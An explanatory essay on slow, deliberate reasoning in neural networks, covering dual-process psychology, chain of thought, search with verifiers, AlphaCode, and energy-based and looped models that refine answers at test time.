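# Slow, Deliberate Reasoning in Neural Networks: Search over Candidate Solutions and the Compute It Should Receive

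## What fast and slow thinking mean for people and for neural networks

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets by fitting the program to examples. Deliberate reasoning in a neural network means using extra computation after a question arrives to work towards an answer, instead of returning the first one. The network may write out intermediate steps, produce many possible answers and check them, or revise a single answer until it passes a test. Most recent work on deliberate reasoning uses large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it, and can therefore answer questions, write programs and do mathematics.

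Researchers often describe the extra computation in terms from psychology. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) groups more than 160 studies under the term "slow thinking". The term comes from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and the survey applies it to models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), which reasons at length before it answers.

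### Two kinds of thinking in people

*Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from Kahneman's book, gives examples of fast and slow thinking. Someone who looks at a photograph of an angry woman sees her anger at once and expects harsh words to follow, without trying to judge her mood. The same person, looking at 17 × 24, recognises a multiplication and can dismiss 123 and 12,609 as answers, but the correct answer, 408, does not come to mind. To find it, the person has to recall the method learned at school, carry out its steps in order and hold the intermediate results in memory. The strain widens the person's pupils, which narrow again when the person finishes or gives up.

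The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West named the fast, automatic kind of thinking System 1 and the slow, effortful kind System 2. Kahneman adopted the names as shorthand and warned that they describe mental work without explaining it. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, adds that fast thinking can handle a lot at once, while slow thinking can handle only a little.

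*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines slow thinking by two features. It needs working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and it allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person explores a supposition while keeping it separate from beliefs about the world. A difference in speed usually accompanies these features but is a poor definition. Evans and Stanovich have also dropped the label "System 1", because many separate brain processes are fast and automatic, and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. In their account, fast processes supply a default answer, which slower reasoning may change. Other psychologists doubt that there are two distinct kinds of thinking.

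Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, asked people for the price of a ball, given that a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, with the bat at $1.05. Respondents who got it right had often written 10 cents and crossed it out in favour of 5, but Frederick never found anyone who had crossed out 5 in favour of 10. This is what we would expect if a fast answer comes first and a check sometimes overrules it. The check is easy, yet many people skip it. Frederick gave this puzzle and two others like it to 3,428 people, most of them university students; 33% solved none and 17% solved all three.

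### What a network computes in one pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers using the model's parameters, and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one, usually by a random draw. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. The program then adds the new token to the text and runs another pass.

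The stack has the same number of layers for every question, so a model goes through the same sequence of operations whether its next token must answer "2 + 2" or a hard problem in number theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recalls an early observation that a model working in one pass "cannot adapt the amount of compute". A longer question does require more arithmetic, but nearly all of it runs in parallel across more positions in the text, so the number of steps that must run one after another hardly grows.

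Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the length of that series for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. They counted simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, along the longest path through one forward pass. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the path has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound, which reaches 11,662 at the greatest length the model accepts. This allows a lot of computation in a single pass, but the bound does not rise when the question gets harder.

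A model can get past this ceiling by writing more tokens, because each token carries a result from the end of one pass to the beginning of the next. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes in sequence. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) estimates that the compute for a response is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens written, so a response a hundred times as long takes about a hundred times as much compute. The intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought.

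In theory, a chain of thought lets a language model solve a much wider range of problems. Almost all language models are transformers, whose layers let every position draw on earlier ones. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results show that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With a chain of unlimited length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

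Experiments support this for tasks that require many steps in a row. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right at every length tested. When the researchers erased that record just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. They also erased the reasoning chains of openly available models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from erasing the answer along with the reasoning, since a finished chain often states the answer. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. The large drop shows that the answer depends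 on what the chain contains, but does not show how much each sentence contributed.

### Four ways to solve one puzzle

Current models correctly answer a puzzle as famous as the bat and ball, so this example uses a hypothetical weak model. Each proposed solution is a pair of prices in cents, the ball first and then the bat. When the model must answer at once, it gives (10, 100) in 70% of attempts, the correct (5, 105) in 20%, and something else in the other 10%. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic that follows is general.

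Each pair is a candidate, a complete or partial proposed solution that one can check, improve or throw away. The generator is the model that produces candidates. The pass rate, p, is the probability that one independent attempt by a given model solves a given problem. Here p is 0.2.

**Answering at once.** The model writes "10 cents" directly after the question. This takes a few forward passes, and the procedure has no step that could catch the mistake.

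**Reasoning in writing.** The model writes a chain of thought before it answers. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 100. Together they cost 2b + 100, which must equal 110, so 2b is 10 and b is 5. Each line follows from the one before by a step small enough for a few passes, and later passes can read it. An early mistake spoils everything after it unless the model notices. If each step succeeds with probability q, given that the earlier ones did, a chain of r steps succeeds with probability q^r. At 95% per step, a chain of four steps comes out right 81% of the time and a chain of fifty only 8%.

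**Drawing many answers and checking them.** The model answers at once, as in the first method, but does so many times, and the attempts differ because it samples tokens at random. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.2, ten attempts give an 89% chance, and 21 are enough for 99%. If the attempts tend to repeat the same mistake, they are not independent, and the formula overestimates the chance of success.

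A verifier, meaning anything that judges a candidate, then has to pick out the right pair. For the puzzle it can be two lines of arithmetic, one testing that the prices add up to 110 and the other that they differ by 100. The pair (10, 100) passes the first test and fails the second, so a verifier that only added up the prices would accept the mistake that people make. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) calls a verifier strong if it rejects a large share of wrong candidates and weak if it lets many of them through. For other problems, the verifier may be a suite of tests that runs a computer program, a proof checker, or a second network that learns to score answers. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) separates a check that settles whether an answer is right, which may take a lot of work, from a score that takes less work but only suggests which candidates to check first.

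Selection is the choice of which candidates to submit when only a few may go forward. Without a verifier, a system could submit the most common answer. For the weak model that would be (10, 100), and drawing more attempts would only make the wrong choice more certain. Researchers therefore distinguish finding a correct answer from choosing it. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not the system can tell which one. A system that submits one of those k attempts can do no better than pass@k and may do much worse. In an example from *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, selection succeeds in 88% of the cases where a correct candidate exists, so accuracy levels off at 88% however many candidates the generator supplies. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, relied on drawing very many programs and filtering them down to a few.

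The average pass rate of a set of problems does not determine its pass@k. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. Its average pass rate is 0.5, for which the formula gives a pass@2 of 75%. The true pass@2 is 50%, because a second attempt never changes the result on any problem.

**Repairing one answer repeatedly.** The first candidate, (10, 100), has a difference of 90 cents, which is ten cents too small. Moving one cent from the ball to the bat keeps the total at 110 and widens the difference by two. The next candidates are (9, 101) and (8, 102), and the fifth repair reaches (5, 105), where the error is zero. The verifier must measure the size and direction of each error as well as detect it, because they determine the next change. The repairs must also run in sequence, whereas ten separate attempts can run at the same time on different machines.

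The last two methods are both forms of search, which means producing candidates and using judgements of them to decide what to try next or what to return. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, reserves it for branching out from partial solutions and pruning the poor ones. A written chain of thought can also contain search, if the model tries an approach in the text, finds a fault and goes back.

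Test-time compute, also known as inference compute, is the computation used to answer a problem after training is finished. It includes generating a chain of thought, making extra attempts and checking them. Making k attempts takes about k times the compute of producing and checking one candidate, plus any compute needed to coordinate them. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes almost no compute, but checking a long program with slow tests may take more than writing it.

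The weak model can reach 5 cents by writing out the algebra, by making many guesses and testing them, or by correcting a bad guess a cent at a time. A person who crosses out "10" and writes "5" reaches the same answer. It is disputed whether such procedures are deliberate reasoning in anything like the psychologists' sense, or only share its slowness and results. A more practical question is how much computation to give them. Two attempts may be enough for one problem while another needs ten thousand, and if the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. A system can seldom detect in advance which kind of problem it has, but it still has to divide its computation and determine when to stop.

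## The claim that search gives a network slow thinking

Some researchers hold that a neural network gains a form of slow thinking when it searches for a solution as a person does, by trying something, seeing whether it works and then trying something else. An early version of this claim comes from work on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) combined a network that chooses moves with a tree search, a program that explores possible continuations of the game. They compared a network that moves without looking ahead to System 1, and used the search "as an analogue of System 2". The network suggests moves to explore, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then trains on those. They likened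 this loop to a player whose intuition improves with study and makes later study more productive.

Yoshua Bengio used the same vocabulary for a different purpose in his NeurIPS lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019). He labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL", where DL is deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He wanted networks that could plan, understand cause and effect, and recombine familiar concepts in situations unlike their training, as a person does when they break a car window with a headrest to escape. He expected these abilities to come mainly from attention, which lets a network concentrate on a few items at a time, and he connected attention with conscious thought. He mentioned search in only one line of the slides, where he assigned efficient, trained search partly to System 1. The lecture is therefore weak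 support for the idea that search is what networks lack.

That idea is central to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, then at Meta. LeCun described an agent with two ways of acting. In Mode-1, which he named by analogy with System 1, a network turns perception directly into action. In Mode-2, the agent proposes a series of actions, and a learned simulator called a world model predicts their consequences. Another module assigns each predicted state an energy, a number that is higher for worse states. The agent repeatedly revises the actions to reduce the total energy until it finds a good plan, then carries out the first step and starts again. LeCun called this reasoning, using the word broadly for any attempt to satisfy constraints or minimise an energy.

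In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that planning with a world model is "what psychologists call System Two". He added that "There's no search in a pure LLM", meaning a large language model without extra machinery. In his view, a system that produces many candidate texts and uses a second network to choose the best does search, but is no longer a pure language model.

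Other recent authors use the term System 2 differently. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) describes models that reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1, as designed to emulate System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, applies the term even to ordinary language models, calling them "quintessential System 2 machines", partly because they write one token at a time. LeCun holds that these ordinary models lack System 2 because his criterion is search, whereas Roitman's is slow, sequential output.

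### The argument and its weak points

Supporters of search argue that hard problems need more computation than one pass through a network provides. They add that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and that networks can do both. They conclude that a system that proposes, checks and revises answers serves the same function as deliberation in people.

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, argue that networks need more computation by comparing them with people. People usually spend longer deciding whether to change careers than deciding what to have for lunch, whereas a standard transformer cannot vary its computation in this way. A chain of thought lets it do so for a whole answer, though not, as Gladstone and colleagues point out, for any single token. Because this works with or without search, the need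 for computation beyond one pass does not by itself show that a network needs search.

Training raises another difficulty, because it can teach a network to produce the results of a long computation in a single pass. In the Hex experiments, the search simulated 10,000 games before each move. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on 400,000 of the search's decisions, and the network then won 87 of 162 games against it without any lookahead. Two equal players could easily produce that margin by chance. But search still improved the trained network's play. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original search. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

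Everyday examples support the idea that checking is easier than producing. Saeed, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Can machines reason non-verbally?*, point out that recognising good writing is much easier than producing it. A maze is a clearer example, because checking a path only requires following it, while finding it may require exploring many dead ends. Yet networks that generate well are often poor at judging whether their own output is plausible, a mismatch that some researchers call the "Generative AI Paradox". Gladstone and colleagues argue that a network should learn to judge explicitly, and they train theirs to score how well an answer fits a question and to use the score to improve the answer.

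Saeed and colleagues tested a trained verifier on visual puzzles in which one of several options completes a pattern. Their network scored the grid with each option in place, and the system chose the option with the highest score. On 379 puzzles it did better than human participants, while general-purpose models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A specially trained verifier can therefore succeed where general models fail. The puzzles supplied every candidate, so the result does not compare checking answers with producing them. How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one varies greatly from task to task, and some tasks have no known reliable check.

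Can a network judge candidate solutions as well as propose them? LeCun and Manyika cite chess and Go, where one network suggests moves, another component evaluates the resulting positions, and the program explores only the promising branches. But rules written by people ultimately determine who wins. A. Raybold made a similar complaint about AlphaCode, a system from the AI company DeepMind that filters its programs by running them on example inputs and outputs from the problem statement. In a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Raybold wrote that AlphaCode showed none of the judgement people bring to such tasks, because that judgement was left to humans.

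We say that people deliberated even when they borrowed a judgement, as programmers do when they run tests that colleagues wrote, or students when they look up answers at the back of the book. A borrowed verifier does limit a system to problems that come with one. A learned verifier is more widely available, but it can be wrong, and a generator adjusted to raise the verifier's score may find answers that exploit the verifier's errors. Saeed and colleagues used a learned verifier to outline prostate tumours on medical scans. The generator proposed two outlines at a time, the verifier scored them, and the system adjusted the generator towards the better one. The results were about as accurate as a trained clinician's, so this verifier was good enough for that task.

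*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) rejects the claim that search gives a network slow thinking, even if the verifier is perfect. It argues that a checker "does not supervise the steps of the search" and that what improves is still System 1. This describes well a system that writes a thousand complete programs and tests them afterwards, since no test result affects how it writes any of them. But in tree search and LeCun's Mode-2, each evaluation affects the next proposal, so the description fits them poorly. The objection therefore depends on whether the system uses its evaluations to guide the search.

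### Whether people have two systems

The comparison also assumes that slow thinking is a distinct kind of thinking, which some psychologists dispute. Evans and Stanovich, who defended the distinction in 2013, quote one critic who wrote that the evidence for two systems "is consistent with single-system accounts".

In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticize the practice of sorting mental processes into two types, arguing that nobody has shown that the features of each type go together. The usual scheme makes one type unconscious, efficient, unintentional and uncontrollable, and the other the reverse. One of their examples, recounted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the bat-and-ball puzzle. The first answer, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no experiment has found a way to make people think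 of a different price first. But it is also intentional, a feature of the other type, because it comes to mind only if the person means to solve the puzzle.

Pennycook, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues replied that the critics had attacked a view that current theorists reject. They said a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types, and the other features need not correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a theory whose single defining feature correlates with nothing else cannot predict anything. They also quoted passages in which their opponents had described one type as fast and effortless and the other as slow and demanding. The quotations are damaging, but they leave open a middle position, which Evans and Stanovich have defended elsewhere, in which the features correlate imperfectly.

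Wim De Neys, who also signed the reply, has since argued for setting aside the question of whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), he doubted that experiments could settle it. Dewey suggested a narrower question, whether people who give more mental resources to a problem switch them on or increase them gradually. De Neys replied in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models Debate* that this version was likely to be just as hard to test. *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making* (Hayes, Stephens and Dunn, 2023) proposes dropping the distinction and treating reasoning as a decision that weighs several cues.

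Whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind or in degree matters less for networks than for people, because a developer can see how much computation a system uses and set it to one attempt, ten or ten thousand without finding a natural boundary between fast and slow. But if slowness, control and intention do not reliably go together in people, then a network's slowness is no evidence of control or intention, though it is often treated as such. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cautiously calls the parallel with human thinking "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns observable behaviour and leaves open how the network produces it.

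*Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, by De Neys, lists four functions of deliberation that we can compare with search: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them, and regulation. Search clearly generates responses, and it can also control them by rejecting a tempting wrong answer. But passing every available test does not explain why a program is correct, so search does not necessarily justify its answers. Andrew Kay, another reader of Aaronson's post, objected to AlphaCode for this reason and wanted a mathematical argument for one of its solutions before trusting such code with a pacemaker.

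### The brute-force objection

AlphaCode generated about a million candidate programs for each problem. Thousands passed the problem's examples, and it then had to choose among them. It solved roughly a third of the problems, about as many as a mediocre human competitor. Many people see this as brute force, because a person thinking through a problem doesn't write a million programs.

Aaronson conceded all of these facts and still found the system astounding. He wrote that, compared with the AI of 20 to 25 years earlier, it was like a dog that could hold meaningful conversations in English, and people were complaining about its grammar. In one example he worked through, AlphaCode had to recognize that a story about singers concealed a system of linear equations, then solve the system by a faster method than the standard one. If such a program had 100 characters, each chosen from 50 symbols,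 a random generator would produce that exact program about once in 10¹⁷⁰ attempts. Many different programs may solve the same problem, but a million random attempts would still almost certainly fail. The network had therefore done most of the narrowing from possible programs to correct ones before the filtering began.

Aaronson also reported a colleague's more worrying observation, that a million might be roughly exponential in the number of lines in the programs. Suppose the generator has a one-half probability of getting each line right, given that the earlier lines are right. A 20-line program then takes about a million attempts on average, and a 40-line program takes about a trillion. If the probability per line rises to three quarters, the 20-line program takes only about 315. In this example, sampling complete programs works up to a certain length and then quickly requires too much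 compute, unless the generator improves or the system can keep the good parts of a failed attempt.

Another reader, Jeff Lun, saw nothing wrong with a million attempts, as long as the computer found a valid solution using less time and energy than a person would. That is enough for anyone who wants working programs, but it does not show that the system deliberates. If only the result matters, a network that recalls the solution instantly has deliberated as much as one that worked it out. So the claim that function matters and resemblance does not is plausible only if "function" includes how the system arrives at its answer.

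### Four hard cases

A machine could string characters together at random until a perfect checker accepts the result as a correct program. Given unlimited time, it will almost surely solve any problem that has a solution, though it takes longer when solutions are rarer. If no solution exists, it runs forever. It never accepts a wrong answer, but its failures don't affect what it tries next, so its billionth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first. The machine is searching in the ordinary technical sense, but all of its competence comes from the checker.

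A conventional chess engine considers moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and switches to a different move when it finds a strong reply to its current choice. It can search longer when its choice keeps changing. It also keeps the positions it explores separate from the one on the board, which resembles the hypothetical thinking that Evans and Stanovich treat as a mark of Type 2 processing. If this counts as deliberate search, computers had it long before modern neural networks. LeCun and Manyika trace the basic idea to the 1960s, and Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, list "trial-and-error search" among the System 2 tasks at which older, rule-based AI excels. Neural networks add the ability to learn good proposals and evaluations, in principle for many subjects besides chess.

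By Roitman's standard, a model that writes at length but never revises is a System 2 machine whatever it writes. Its written steps may solve a problem that it could not have answered at once, but it cannot recover from a mistake. One could test for this by inserting a wrong line early in its reasoning and seeing whether it ever goes back. The search account is also limited because following a known procedure is another form of slow thinking. Someone who works out 17 × 24 by the school method is thinking slowly by any psychologist's definition, yet need not compare candidates or revise anything.

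With practice, a network can learn to answer correctly at once. The Hex network that learned from the tree search is a real example. LeCun expects the same in his design, where a skill first worked out in Mode-2 is "compiled" into a network that can act in Mode-1. Something similar may happen in people. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticises the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other cannot. So a correct answer to a hard problem does not prove that the person or network deliberated at the time. The practised network is weaker on problems that differ from those it has practised, because it has no way to spend more effort on them.

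### Functional criteria for deliberate search

These cases suggest four criteria, none of which requires consciousness, language or a resemblance to the brain.

- *Variable effort:* the system spends more computation on some problems than on others, according to their difficulty or to how the work is going.
- *Evaluation:* something judges the candidates, and its judgements carry information about which ones are right.
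- *Revision:* those judgements change what the system tries next.
- *Control over stopping:* the system can end its work because of what it has found, or because further work looks unlikely to help.

| Case | Variable effort | Evaluation | Revision | Control over stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator with a perfect checker | Yes | Yes | No | Only on success |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
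| Model that writes at length but never revises | Length varies, perhaps not with difficulty | No | No | No |
| Network that answers at once from practice | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaCode with a million samples per problem | No | Yes | No | No |

By these criteria, AlphaCode searches but deliberates very little, though a system that meets all four criteria may well solve fewer problems. Systems can also meet the criteria to different degrees. For example, a system that uses test results to rewrite one faulty line revises more precisely than one that only avoids repeating a failed program.

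The list overlaps with one by Gladstone and colleagues, who name variable computation, a measure of uncertainty, and verification as three facets of System 2 thinking. Uncertainty is not a separate item among the four criteria because it matters here mainly as a guide to revising and stopping. Variable effort is less common than the label "reasoning model" suggests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests models on questions about what other people believe, observes that current systems typically run in one fixed mode for each problem instead of adapting to its difficulty. In some of its tests, a model without built-in reasoning that was given a simple prompt to think in steps did better than a model built to deliberate.

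Control over stopping depends heavily on the verifier. The tumour-outlining system of Saeed and colleagues stops when the verifier's scores settle, and the energy-based model of Gladstone and colleagues can stop when the energy no longer falls. Scores can settle as easily on a wrong answer as on a right one, so a system with a poor verifier may vary its effort, revise its candidates and control when it stops, and still return a mistake.

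## Improving one candidate step by step

A system can improve a single candidate repeatedly, as the weak model did when it moved one cent at a time from the ball's price to the bat's. At each step it needs a way to decide how to change the candidate and whether to continue. Researchers have built such systems in three ways. Some train a network to score candidates and then adjust the candidate to raise its score. Others pass a network's internal state through the same layers many times before reading out an answer. A language model can also write an answer, look for faults in it and write a better one.

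### Descending an energy

An energy is a number E(x, y) that a network assigns to a problem x and a candidate y, lower when the two fit better. If y consists of numbers that can change smoothly, calculus gives the direction of improvement. The derivative dE/dy is the slope of the energy at the current candidate. Where the slope is positive, increasing y raises the energy, so y should go down. The update is

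y_new = y − a · dE/dy

where a, the step size, sets how far each step goes. A candidate made of many numbers has a slope for each of them, and the list of slopes is the gradient, which gives the procedure its name, gradient descent. Developers train networks in the same way, except that training changes the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and the candidate moves.

The bat-and-ball puzzle is a small example. If the ball costs y cents, the bat costs y + 100, and the pair exceeds the stated total by 2y − 10 cents. The energy can be the square of that excess, E = (2y − 10)², which is zero at the right answer and positive everywhere else. The slope of E is 8y − 40. Starting from the tempting answer of 10 cents with a step size of 0.1, the candidate moves as follows.

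| Steps taken | Ball price y | Energy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5.04 | 0.0064 | 0.32 |

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 8a, which is 0.2 here, so the steps shrink as the error does. A step size of 0.125 would reach 5 cents in one step, 0.25 would move the candidate back and forth between 10 and 0 forever, and anything larger would move it further away with each step. Nobody can work out the best step size in advance for a learned energy with thousands of dimensions, so researchers find a good one by trial and error.

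This energy has a single valley. Suppose instead that the slope is (y − 1)(y − 3)(y − 6), which gives valleys at 1 and 6 with a ridge between them at 3. If we set the energy to zero at 6, it is 10.4 at 1 and 15.75 at 3. With a step size of 0.1, a candidate that starts at 4 moves to 4.6, 5.41 and 6.04 and settles at 6, the best answer. A candidate that starts at 2 moves to 1.6, 1.23 and 1.04 and settles at 1. The slope there is zero, so further steps change nothing, even though 6 is a much better answer. Such a point is called a local minimum. A system can start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy, or add random noise to each step so that the candidate sometimes gets over a ridge. Both remedies take more computation, and neither is certain to work.

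### Networks that learn the energy

For most problems nobody can write down a useful energy, so a network has to learn one. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) started from random numbers, took five steps down the network's current energy, and compared the result with the correct answer. They then adjusted the network's parameters so that the same five steps would end closer to that answer. Five steps seldom reach a minimum, so extra steps at test time might have made the answer worse. To prevent this, the researchers saved finished candidates and used some of them as later starting points, which also trained the network on the region near the minimum.

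They trained on graphs (sets of points joined by links of given lengths) with up to ten points and tested on graphs with fifteen. For shortest paths, the average squared error on the larger graphs was 0.046, compared with 0.108 for a recurrent network and 1.41 for a network that answered in one pass. For adding lists of numbers larger than those in training, the error was 0.002, compared with 0.158 for the best competing method. The advantage almost disappeared on harder versions of two matrix problems, where the errors were 0.207 and 0.208, compared with 0.210 and 0.212 for the best competing methods. The method also performed poorly when answers had to take discrete values, such as yes or no.

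Du and colleagues use complexity theory to argue for the approach. The 3-SAT problem is to set variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause requires at least one of three settings. An energy can count the broken clauses, which takes little computation even for large problems. If a widely held conjecture is true, a network that wrote out a solution in one pass would, in the worst case, have to grow exponentially with the problem. A far smaller network could therefore learn the energy. But they concede that finding the energy's minimum would in principle take a similar amount of computation. The difficulty then lies in the number of steps and the local minima along the way, rather than in the size of the network.

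### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone and colleagues applied the method to language in July 2025. Tokens are discrete, so their Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) adjusts a smooth candidate instead, a list of probabilities for the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The list starts out random. At each step, the network computes the energy of the text so far and the list together, and the update shifts probability towards tokens that fit better. During training, the model took two or three steps and the researchers compared the final list with the actual next token, so no one had to label answers as right or wrong.

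The energy is meant to supply the three properties they require of slow thinking. Taking more steps varies the computation, an energy that stays high marks an uncertain prediction, and comparing energies verifies one candidate against another. They want all three in every prediction, and ordinary transformers provide none of them. The energy reflected uncertainty without special training. Easy tokens such as "the" and "but" reached low energies quickly, while the energy for "fox" and "problem" stayed high and did not settle.

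The best-known result from Gladstone and colleagues is a scaling rate up to 35% higher than that of a strong version of the standard transformer. The scaling rate here is how quickly a model's prediction error falls with more training data. They list model sizes from 6 million to 708 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens, but they measured scaling with data on the smallest size and confirmed it on a model with 49 million. They estimate that leading language models are about a thousand times larger than theirs and train on a thousand times more data.

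Although EBTs improve faster, they still have a higher error than transformers trained with the same amount of compute. Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. *Transformers Energized*, a news summary of the work, reports that EBTs needed about ten times as much training compute as transformers to reach the same perplexity, and improved only 3% faster as compute increased. If both trends continued unchanged, EBTs would need about 10³⁴ times more compute to catch up. Both figures are rounded, so the true number could be very different, but it would still be impractical. In a blog post, Gladstone accepts that EBTs still lag behind for a given number of parameters or amount of compute, but expects them to overtake transformers eventually. The stronger argument for EBTs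 is that they learn more from each piece of data, which matters if developers run short of text before they run short of compute.

The other headline result is that extra computation at test time improved the EBT's perplexity by up to 29% more than the transformer's. The transformer did not improve at all, because running it again on the same token gives the same output. The comparison also left out chain of thought, which does not help models this small. The experiment therefore shows that an EBT can benefit from extra passes on a single token, but it did not test whether this works better than using the same compute for written reasoning.

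Some of the gain came from taking more steps, and some from running several descents and keeping the result with the lowest energy. On a test of closing brackets correctly, more steps alone improved perplexity by 7%, and the two together improved it by 19%. Both gains disappeared when the researchers trained with a fixed step size instead of a random one. On the same test, the benefit of choosing among five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14% during training, which they took as a sign that larger models would gain more. They did not see this growth on their other benchmarks.

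EBTs did poorly when one question had many good answers. Given a caption such as "giraffe with a long neck", they often produced a blurry image. Gladstone and colleagues think training merges the valleys around the different giraffe images into one, whose lowest point is an average of those images. Cleaning up a noisy image comes closer to having one right answer. Diffusion models do this in many small stages, but the EBT did better with three passes than a diffusion model did with 300.

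Ten months after the paper appeared, no independent laboratory had published a replication, according to Rudraraju (2026) in *Energy-Based Transformers*. The nearest independent work, *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha, 2025), presents an energy-based language model with a different design. It proves that the model's updates become gradient descent under certain conditions, but the models that met those conditions were not necessarily the best.

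Refinement can also make up for a lack of training data. In *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, Saeed, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to outline the digits 0 to 5 in noisy images and gave it four examples of each of the digits 6 to 9. The system then refined its outlines of the new digits with a learned verifier, much as the tumour-outlining system did. The refined outlines were about as good as those of a standard network trained on 6,000 examples of the new digits.

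### Updating a hidden state

A network can refine its work without scoring it. A recurrent or looped network can do this by repeatedly updating its hidden state, the set of numbers it holds between its input and its output. On each pass, the same layers use the problem x and the current state z to compute a new state. After the last pass, a final layer converts the state into an answer. More passes add sequential computation without adding parameters, but each new state is not guaranteed to be better than the last.

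*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on running such networks for more passes than in training. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small problems and found that they could solve larger ones by running more passes. A year later Bansal and colleagues found that too many passes could ruin the answer, which they called overthinking. They reduced overthinking by feeding the original question into the network again at every pass.

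Jonas Geiping and colleagues applied the idea to a language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more produce the output. *LoopCD* (2026) describes the layout with 32 repetitions, in which eight layers of parameters carry out 132 layers of computation. More repetitions greatly improved the model's performance on reasoning tasks, and its hidden state settled faster in some contexts than in others. Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept because they trained only one at scale. Extra repetitions add no text, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, whereas a chain of thought grows with every step. But people cannot read a hidden state as they can a chain of thought.

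The most widely discussed networks of this kind are very small and solve puzzles. Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters in two networks, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed computation, a design its developers based on the brain. After training on about 1,000 examples per task, it solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The language models they tested, including R1, solved none of them.

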